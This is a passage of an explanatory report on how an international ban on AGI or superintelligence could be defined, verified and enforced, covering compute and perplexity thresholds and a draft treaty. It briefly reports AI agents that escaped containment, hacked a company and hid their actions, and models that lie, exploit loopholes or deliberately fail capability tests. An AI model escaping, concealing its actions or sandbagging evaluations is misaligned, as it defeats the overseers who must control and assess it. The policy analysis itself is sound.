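# An international ban on AI that could replace all human labour: how it could be written, verified and enforced

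## What would be banned, and why seek an agreement between states?

A ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an agreement among states to stop anyone, governments included, from building AI that can do nearly all paid work. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, but the idea has supporters. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, a still more capable kind of AI, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

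Both of those calls name superintelligence. Whether they would also stop AGI depends on what the two words mean.

### AGI, narrow AI and superintelligence

A widely used definition of AGI comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which is trying to build it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, and the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

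A ban on AI that could replace workers would cover highly autonomous AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people. "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a person at every step. "Economically valuable work" makes the test about jobs, so a system would not have to be conscious or think like a human to be covered. The standard should probably be slightly lower than "outperform", because an employer can replace someone with a machine that is only as good but costs less.

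The ban would not cover narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, or a self-driving car, which does one job.

Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. The fullest draft of a treaty against it is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and AGI as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently. A system that could do every desk job but couldn't mend a pipe might meet the paper's definition of AGI, but whether it met the charter's would depend on how much of the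 economy's work is done at desks. Sanders uses a third description, a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control".

In December 2026 people disagree about whether AGI is already here. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think it might be about this model" when discussing the arrival of AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, adds that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to judge whether Astra qualifies. Astra works directly inside other software. According to OpenAI, it can lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Other models are strong too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards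 and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test AI, use a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models completed 28.5 of its 32 steps on average. People still do most paid work, however, and Fried cautions that it is unclear how well Astra handles such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

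Brockman uses the term "AGI" loosely. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had contractual force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman noted that it no longer does. A treaty would have to give it legal force again, which is a hard drafting problem.

### How developers make AI more capable

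Progress in AI comes from computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power, or compute, means specialised chips running in large numbers. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them at one site in Texas. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels that figure speculative.

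Algorithms, the methods that turn those operations into ability, keep getting more efficient. By the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in five years (10^25 divided by 3^5). A single invention can also bring a sudden drop. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold by itself, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A limit on compute alone would therefore weaken every year, so some drafts also restrict research.

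Data is the material the model learns from, such as text, computer code, images and worked solutions to problems. It can also include answers from another company's model. Developers call training on these answers distillation, and it lets a trailing company gain some of a leading company's abilities cheaply.

A ban could treat the stages of a model's life differently. In training, an automated process adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its data. In post-training, which follows that first large run, developers train the model further to add skills or shape its behaviour, for instance by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but would stop the training of stronger ones. That only works if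 the halt comes early enough. They argue that once somebody has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm just by running, controls have to cover inference too, which would be more invasive. If Brockman is right about Astra, a ban on AGI already has this problem.

The terms verification and enforcement come from arms control. Verification is gathering evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, such as by counting chips in a data centre or interviewing researchers. Enforcement is what others do to prevent, stop or punish a breach, from diplomatic pressure and sanctions to more forceful measures. An agreement needs both, because even good verification won't stop a state that breaks the rules openly, and a state with the power to punish can't use it well without knowing who is cheating.

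### The reasons for a ban

People who want a ban have quite different dangers in mind, and some of those dangers have little to do with superintelligence.

Mass unemployment is the concern most directly tied to labour replacement. Scher and colleagues name it among the problems a halt would ease, though it isn't their main concern. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. AI that can do nearly every task at least as well as a person would leave them far fewer tasks to move to. One reply from economics is that people would still find work wherever machine time is scarce and better spent elsewhere. Even if they did, competition could push their wages below what they can live on if running a machine costs less than a living wage.

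Lost bargaining power is a separate worry that generous benefits would not remove. Workers can strike, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. This gives ordinary people some power over those who govern them. If AI could replace people in all these roles, the public might live comfortably on payments from whoever owned or controlled the machines, but have no way to insist that the payments continue. The argument holds even for AI that is perfectly obedient and no cleverer than a competent professional. A ban that covered only superintelligence would solve neither of these problems.

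The main motive behind most current drafts is the fear that humans will lose control of AI, chiefly of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI model's behaviour comes out of automated training, and that nobody can inspect the weights and set a goal by hand. Models are nonetheless getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A system far more capable than people, with goals that don't specifically include human survival, might disempower humanity to stop people from building rival systems, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. As evidence that developers can't yet prevent this, Scher and colleagues point to current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to train this behaviour out.

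Sanders cites a more recent case. Axios reported that during a safety exercise, over a thousand OpenAI agents (models acting on their own) escaped containment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. This is evidence that containment can fail, but it is weaker evidence about takeover, since the agents were only trying to finish an assignment.

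The likelihood of the worst outcome is a matter of judgement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Their case for a halt doesn't depend on a higher estimate, because they hold that no government would accept a 10% risk of extinction from anything else.

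AI research is paid work, so an AGI that can do most paid work can very likely do AI research, and might then produce superintelligence within months or a few years. For that reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues, although it names superintelligence, aims to halt progress before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research. That would prevent most of what a person worried about jobs wants to stop, whereas a ban that permitted everything short of a superhuman mind would not.

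Concentration of power is a concern at several levels of capability. Governments can use AI well short of AGI for mass surveillance and propaganda. AGI would add the loss of bargaining power just described, and superintelligence might give its owners an unrivalled economic and military position. Scher and colleagues think that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Sanders makes a similar complaint about "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and his case, as Axios reported it, is about power and control, not job losses. A ban also carries some of this risk, because it would centralise AI infrastructure and put researchers under surveillance. Scher and colleagues concede this but judge the risk smaller than that of continuing without a ban.

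The last motive is to prevent war between rivals. Nuclear deterrence works while each side believes that it could strike back after an attack. A state that expected its rival's AI to take that ability away might prefer to attack first, while it still could. A narrow military system could take it away without replacing any workers, and a ban on AGI would leave such a system legal unless the text covered it separately. A ban would do more to reduce fear of a rival's breakthrough in general AI, provided each side could check that the other had stopped working on it.

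### Why one country's ban would fall short

The charter that defines AGI also warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Companies in such a race have a reason to continue even if they would rather stop, because a rival that continues would build AGI anyway. The same is true of states. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A joint pause by the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. A pause by China alone would not delay progress at the frontier, since the leading models are American.

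Other measurements from about that time agree. Epoch AI's index, which combines many capability tests, showed Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The lag is the time since an American model first showed the same ability. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. On those that DeepSeek selected, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that aren't public.

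In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at front-end coding in one ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as resetting the race overnight. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports an argument by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the old lag of six to eight months no longer held. But Kimi K3 trailed the leading models in tests of hacking skill. UK AISI and CAISI found that it averaged 17 steps on a simulated network attack, where the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tries, while the leading models did so in about 20.

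Estimates of the overall gap since then mostly fall somewhere between those two pictures:

- SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, gives scores on Epoch AI's index of 163 for Claude Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic, and 158 for Kimi K3. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points is worth roughly four months.
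- Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, Epoch AI also found. The strongest Chinese models are often open-weight, but this compares kinds of release and not countries.
- On a set of narrow hacking tasks, AISI matched two Chinese open-weight models with closed models released four and five months earlier. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months.
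- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in a state-owned newspaper, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage like that can't be converted into months.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, has the gap widening again, to as much as nine months, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

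Six months still looks like a reasonable middle figure, though perhaps a slightly generous one for the summer of 2026. It has weaknesses that better tests wouldn't fix. The comparisons use models that the public can see, and OpenAI held Astra back for extra safety testing, so the gap between the laboratories may be larger. The lag also reflects a period in which both countries are developing new models. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, which it accuses of using fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. If distillation on that scale explains much of China's pace, an American pause would slow China too, because there would be no new American models to copy. SCSP grants that Chinese engineers have made real gains of their own and that test scores can't separate the two causes.

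The exact length of the American lead has little effect on the argument about a national ban, because both two weeks and nine months are far shorter than the halt Scher and colleagues want. That halt could last decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Reaching the American frontier is also not the same as reaching superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how long it would take to get from one to the other. The length of the lead matters more to a government deciding whether to sign an agreement, because a country with a longer lead has more to give up.

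## How can a ban define something that may not exist yet?

What a country gives up by signing depends on what the agreement bans, which is hard to define. Most supporters want to ban an ability, but nobody can measure a system's abilities before it is built. Inspectors can measure other things in advance, such as the size of a training run, but these are only loosely related to what the finished system can do. Proposals so far define the ban by capability, a combination of properties, training compute, type of research, or a model's score at predicting text.

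### Capability

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas define superintelligence by capability in their bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

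Despite the name, the first test covers AGI. A system only has to match people over a broad range of tasks, whereas Scher and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for AI substantially smarter than humans at all of them. The test is wider than most definitions of AGI in one respect, because it doesn't require autonomy, so a model that only responds to questions could still meet it.

The definition also includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" these capabilities. Without those words, a developer could evade the ban by stopping just short of the finished product, or by training a model to refuse certain tasks and then claiming it can't do them.

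A capability test targets what people fear, and it doesn't go out of date when someone finds a cheaper way to train models. But courts would have to decide what its terms mean. "Human" could refer to an average adult or to the best specialist in each field. A "broad range" could be ten tasks or ten thousand. Ordinary chatbots already beat the average adult at many written tasks, so a court could find that models that have been on sale for years are illegal superintelligence. Another court could find that nothing qualifies yet.

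A definition can also take effect too late. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. It argues that a rule triggered only by that outcome is useless, because nobody will be left to enforce it.

She compares such a ban to Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring, manipulative techniques and the untargeted scraping of facial images. As she reads it, a company may still build these systems internally and breaches the prohibition only by selling or using them, for which the penalty is mainly a fine. She expects companies to treat an AGI ban of this kind as multinationals treat tax law, keeping to the letter while avoiding perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to achieve. She also says that Article 5 takes effect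 only once the harm is measurable, which is a little harsh, since scraping faces is a breach whether or not anyone can show harm. Her point about development is more important, because a rule about sales comes too late for a system that might be dangerous as soon as it runs.

A version of this objection applies to the second half of the Sanders-Casar definition and to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. Both definitions refer to what a system could do, so they can apply before any disaster, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets them. The draft treaty avoids this problem with a legal presumption that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. A prosecutor would therefore not have to prove anything about the model's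 abilities.

The lawyer proposes banning precursors, defined as precisely as in nuclear agreements, which use quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Her illustrative examples for AI include the ability to replicate without help, to acquire resources at scale and to deceive systematically. She regards limits on compute as a crude substitute that companies would learn to get around. But the nuclear comparison arguably favours limits on compute. Inspectors can weigh plutonium before anybody builds a bomb, but they can't measure a model's ability to deceive until the model exists, and a deceptive model might deliberately do badly on the test.

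One reader replied in the comments that wording matters less than the lawyer thinks. The reader argued that sanctions and strikes on enrichment plants have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and that lawyers had little to do with it. A regulator facing a company that was engineering airborne Ebola would look for a response certain to contain it, whether or not the company was technically compliant. The reader favoured capping training runs if superintelligence turns out to need enormous scale, but had no policy to offer if a clever algorithm is enough. The lawyer welcomed the caps but answered that companies will tell their lawyers to find a way around whatever text governments sign. Both points seem right, because governments can respond to another state's obvious breach however the text is worded, but a national court can only convict a company of breaking a rule that the court can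 apply.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a less sweeping version of the capability test. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A chess program has only high intelligence, and a self-driving car lacks generality. A language model that answers one question at a time may be general and intelligent, but it has little autonomy. The definition in OpenAI's charter has much the same parts, with "highly autonomous" corresponding to autonomy, "most economically valuable work" roughly to generality, and "outperform humans" to intelligence.

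This makes clear what developers may still build, which referring only to human-level performance does not. For example, a hospital could still use an excellent diagnostic system, and a warehouse could still use robots that work all night.

Autonomy isn't a fixed property of a model. A short program can turn a model that answers single questions into an agent without changing its weights. The program feeds each answer back in as the next prompt, gives the model a web browser and tells it to carry on until the job is done. A company could also make a worker-replacing agent look like a tool by having a person click "approve" every hour. A ban on the combination would therefore have to cover models that others could easily turn into agents, as Sanders and Casar do, or else regulate only finished products. The first option would cover most capable general models. A ban on the combination would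 also need three thresholds, where a plain capability test needs one, and none of them has a standard unit.

### Training compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do. They use compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Their draft sets these limits:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
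- Between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold), the developer must report the run in advance and get approval.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body may grant for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
- For models that already exist when the agreement starts, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

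The last limit exists because many strong models are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments can't recall weights that people have downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

A developer can work out in advance which limit applies, using a standard rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

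Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which brings the total to six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs

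6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just over the Strict Threshold, and the developer could make the run legal by leaving out 1% of the text.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With the 14.8 trillion tokens that its developer reported, the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues list. Developers could try to get around a limit by using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

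A numerical limit is much less open to dispute than a phrase like "human cognitive performance". The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a precedent by capping American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Unlike the power of a 150-kiloton explosion, however, the ability of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP increases every year. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run at the Strict Threshold will, after t years, produce a model as capable as one that takes 3^t × 10^24 FLOP to train today. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 66 times the threshold, and 3^t reaches 66 when t is about 3.8. On that trend, someone could legally train a model by the middle of 2029 that is as good as GPT-5 was on its release in August 2025.

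The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, when waiting would be a security risk. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Each reduction would also extend the controls to smaller computers, and eventually to ordinary ones.

Post-training weakens a compute limit in another way. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI becomes more capable through larger pretraining runs (the first, long stage of training). Meanwhile, companies were turning to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. A limit on training doesn't count the operations used for this reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024,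 roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning began to spread. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that they caused the acceleration.

The draft's separate limit on post-training would have had some effect. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training V3. If R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, then very roughly 7 × 10^23 was used for post-training, several times what the draft would allow. But R1 was an early attempt, and post-training methods are also coming to need less compute.

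### Kinds of research

Because better methods wear down any limit on compute, the draft treaty also restricts the search for better methods. A version of its text is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. There, *Article VIII* lists five categories of restricted research:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
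- ways to train a model across scattered computers, or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would then sort each activity into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent.

Of the five approaches, this one takes effect earliest. It could stop a discovery that would let developers train AGI on a few machines, which a compute limit would miss. The draft by Scher and colleagues adds a whitelist of techniques that officials have approved, and any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. A developer would have to show officials a new method before using it in such a run, so the rules would cover even methods that officials had not foreseen when they wrote them.

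The categories are very broad, though. The first could include work to cut the electricity that chatbots use. The third could include the kind of logic-based programs that universities have studied since the 1950s. Safety researchers who learn how a model works may also learn how to improve it. The text forbids teaching and publishing banned research as well as doing it, so American courts would probably have to decide whether it violates freedom of speech. A similar question arose in 1979, when the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

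Scher and colleagues' definition of frontier methods also has a gap, because it leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A program that turns a question-answering model into an independent worker changes no parameters, so the research that matters most to someone worried about jobs might stay legal.

### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026 two of OpenAI's leaders, chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Measuring capability this way would take account of better algorithms as well as more chips. Under their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits would move over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considers this a fancy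 way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal isn't a ban, since OpenAI intends to keep building smarter AI, but a treaty could use the same measurement and set a fixed limit.

The measurement is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The model goes through a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p1, p2 and so on up to pN are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that really did come next, then

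log-perplexity = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) ÷ N

Lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that was certain and correct every time would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers also call log-perplexity pretraining loss, because they measure it on the model right after pretraining.

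Eight days before the Altman and Brockman piece, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a good predictor on a very large amount of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

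Unlike a FLOP limit, a limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms become more efficient, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss even when the number of chips stays the same. A developer can also check the loss during training and stop before crossing the limit.

Governments would have to agree on the number quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The data come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the faster fall is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), who reports Ord's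 worry in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which it published its own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

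Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A regulator who watched only loss would have missed nearly all of the progress in between.

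The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Inspectors might catch some of this by training the model briefly on ordinary text to see whether the loss recovers. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice environments contributed to some recent incidents.

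It also isn't yet possible to compare one company's number with another's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. This is probably the easiest problem to fix. Inspectors could give every company the same secret text and score the models per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for a ban, because it lets a company build AGI without changing the number at all.

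Kaplan would also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already publishes something close to this last measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This measures labour replacement in one important profession, though it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

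### The five tests applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because Brockman has suggested that it might be AGI. The five approaches give different answers:

- The Sanders-Casar definition probably covers it. The tasks that OpenAI reports for it, from tax returns to research mathematics, look like a broad range. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that a system which might make critical errors in real work doesn't match human performance.
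- On Aguirre's test Astra is clearly general and intelligent. It also works directly inside other software, so the dispute would be about how much supervision it needs.
- It is far over the compute limit. By the conversion that Scher and colleagues use, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, and that many H100s would get there in under three hours.
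- The research categories apply to people's work and not to a finished model. They would have outlawed much of the work that produced Astra, and they would outlaw using it to find better training methods.
- A perplexity limit of 0.70 would permit it, since OpenAI described that level in November as still to come.

Only the compute limit shows with certainty whether a system is banned, but it has little to do with jobs. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, which nobody thinks can replace most workers.

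If Brockman is right and OpenAI has already built AGI, a ban on creating it can't work quite as its supporters intended. Governments could leave existing models in use and stop stronger ones, as Scher and colleagues propose. This might still prevent superintelligence, but it would do much less to prevent unemployment, because employers could keep replacing people with existing models and programmers could keep building better tools around them. Protecting jobs would require limits on using models as well as on training them.

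The other option is to withdraw systems that already exist. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, and their definition is broad enough that it might include products with hundreds of millions of users. To avoid that, courts or regulators would probably read the definition narrowly, which would also exempt some systems that Sanders and Casar meant to cover.

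The law shouldn't depend on what developers call their models. A company that announces AGI today gets publicity and faces no legal consequences, but under a ban it would have a strong incentive to claim that its model was just a tool.

### Whether "replaces all labour" can be tested

A ban can't do this if "all human labour" is taken literally, because no finite set of trials can show that a system does every job, and a single job it can't do is enough to put it outside the definition. Some work will also stay with people for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a law that requires a human judge or an audience that has paid to hear a human singer, and a company could always point to those jobs. This is a good reason for a ban to refer to "most" economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does.

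"Most" can be tested, at least roughly. Examiners could list the tasks that people are paid to do, draw a random sample, and have the system and experienced workers do each one while judges compare the results without knowing which is which. The quantity of interest would be

share = (wages paid for tasks the system does at least as well as a typical worker) ÷ (all wages paid)

and a ban could apply when the share passed one half. Whether physical work belongs in the total would make a large difference, and the drafters would have to decide it openly. Including it might exempt a system that could do every office job in the world.

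Sampling also limits what such a test could show. If a system succeeds at all of 300 randomly chosen tasks, the examiners can be 95% confident only that it fails at fewer than about 1% of tasks (the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). That is precise enough to decide whether the system can do more than half of the tasks, but not whether an employer could do without people, because a job combines many tasks and the rare failures may be the expensive ones. A sample of short tasks would also not show whether a system can run a six-month project without losing track of it.

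Developers normally want their models to score well, but a company facing a ban would want its model to fail the test and might train it to do so. Examiners would therefore need the model itself, permission to train it further, and some idea of what it could do inside the company before the test. Even then, they could only examine a system that somebody had already built, so such a test is better suited to deciding whether employers may use a system than to preventing its creation. Prevention would still depend on cruder limits on compute and research.

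## What do the draft agreements say?

An agreement that limits compute and research has to specify who sets the limits, who adjusts them as methods improve, and who decides when they can end. Scher and colleagues cover these questions in more detail than anyone else. Their draft has fifteen articles, most of them with precedents in earlier treaties. They describe its numbers as guesses, and they expect governments to divide its contents among several agreements in practice. Governments did this with nuclear weapons, where one treaty created the inspectorate, another limited the spread of the weapons, and others cut the American and Soviet arsenals.

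### What a country would promise

Article I contains the central promises. A country that joins agrees:

- not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to
- to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so
- not to do or permit anything that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence)
- to help other members stop outsiders from building it, or at least not get in the way.

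This goes well beyond the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 (NPT), on which Scher and colleagues model the article. In the NPT's first article, countries with nuclear weapons promise only not to hand them over or help others make them. A 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people is a closer precedent, because it dealt with a new weapon early. But it covers only the use and transfer of these lasers, so a laboratory could still make one. Scher and colleagues want to rule out even the accidental creation of superintelligence. Nobody knows which advance would create it, so they forbid the steps that lead there.

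Article I doesn't mention AGI, but the draft would block it indirectly through its limits on training and research. If a developer still got close to AGI within those limits, officials could pause the training run once monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities". But their job would be to prevent human extinction, so they might not worry about an obedient AI accountant, even if it replaced large numbers of human accountants.

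### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would set policy and the budget. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would count chips, check how their owners use them, classify research and test new models. Either government could veto that body's decisions. Other countries would have no vote on the Council, though it could invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information. Each country would send a representative to the division that classifies research.

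The two governments could block individual projects in other countries. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. For example, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a model in this range would have to disclose all its code and give officials supervised access to its data. Either inspector could then refuse approval or demand changes.

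The need for unanimity lets either government block action against itself. Suppose China believes that an American data centre is training an illegal model. It notifies the United States, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If China finds the explanation unconvincing, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. But both members must approve the inspection, so the United States could veto it. The United States could also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement, and so avoid penalties such as extra monitoring or the loss of chips.

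Scher and colleagues borrow this mechanism from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it works differently there. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. That rule can't work in a council of two, because if one member accused the other, neither could vote.

Under the draft, Washington and Beijing would instead each receive everything the technical body collects and check it against their own intelligence. Each could also act against a violator without the Council's permission. Two superpowers would probably behave this way under any treaty, but it means the agreement has a formal way to judge every country except the two with the most advanced AI.

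### What would stay legal

People could keep using existing models. Companies would still own their chips but would have to house large clusters in monitored buildings. The head of the technical body could exempt safe projects from the training limits, unless either government objected. The text also encourages research on single applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks".

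Because of these exemptions, a lorry driver could lose work to a self-driving vehicle without anyone breaking the agreement. The draft would prevent one system from doing nearly all paid work, but many narrow systems together might still do much of it.

The technical body would also watch for better ways of prompting existing models. Its main response would be to tighten the limits on training, chips and research, but tighter limits wouldn't take an improved model out of use.

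### Changing the agreement, and leaving it

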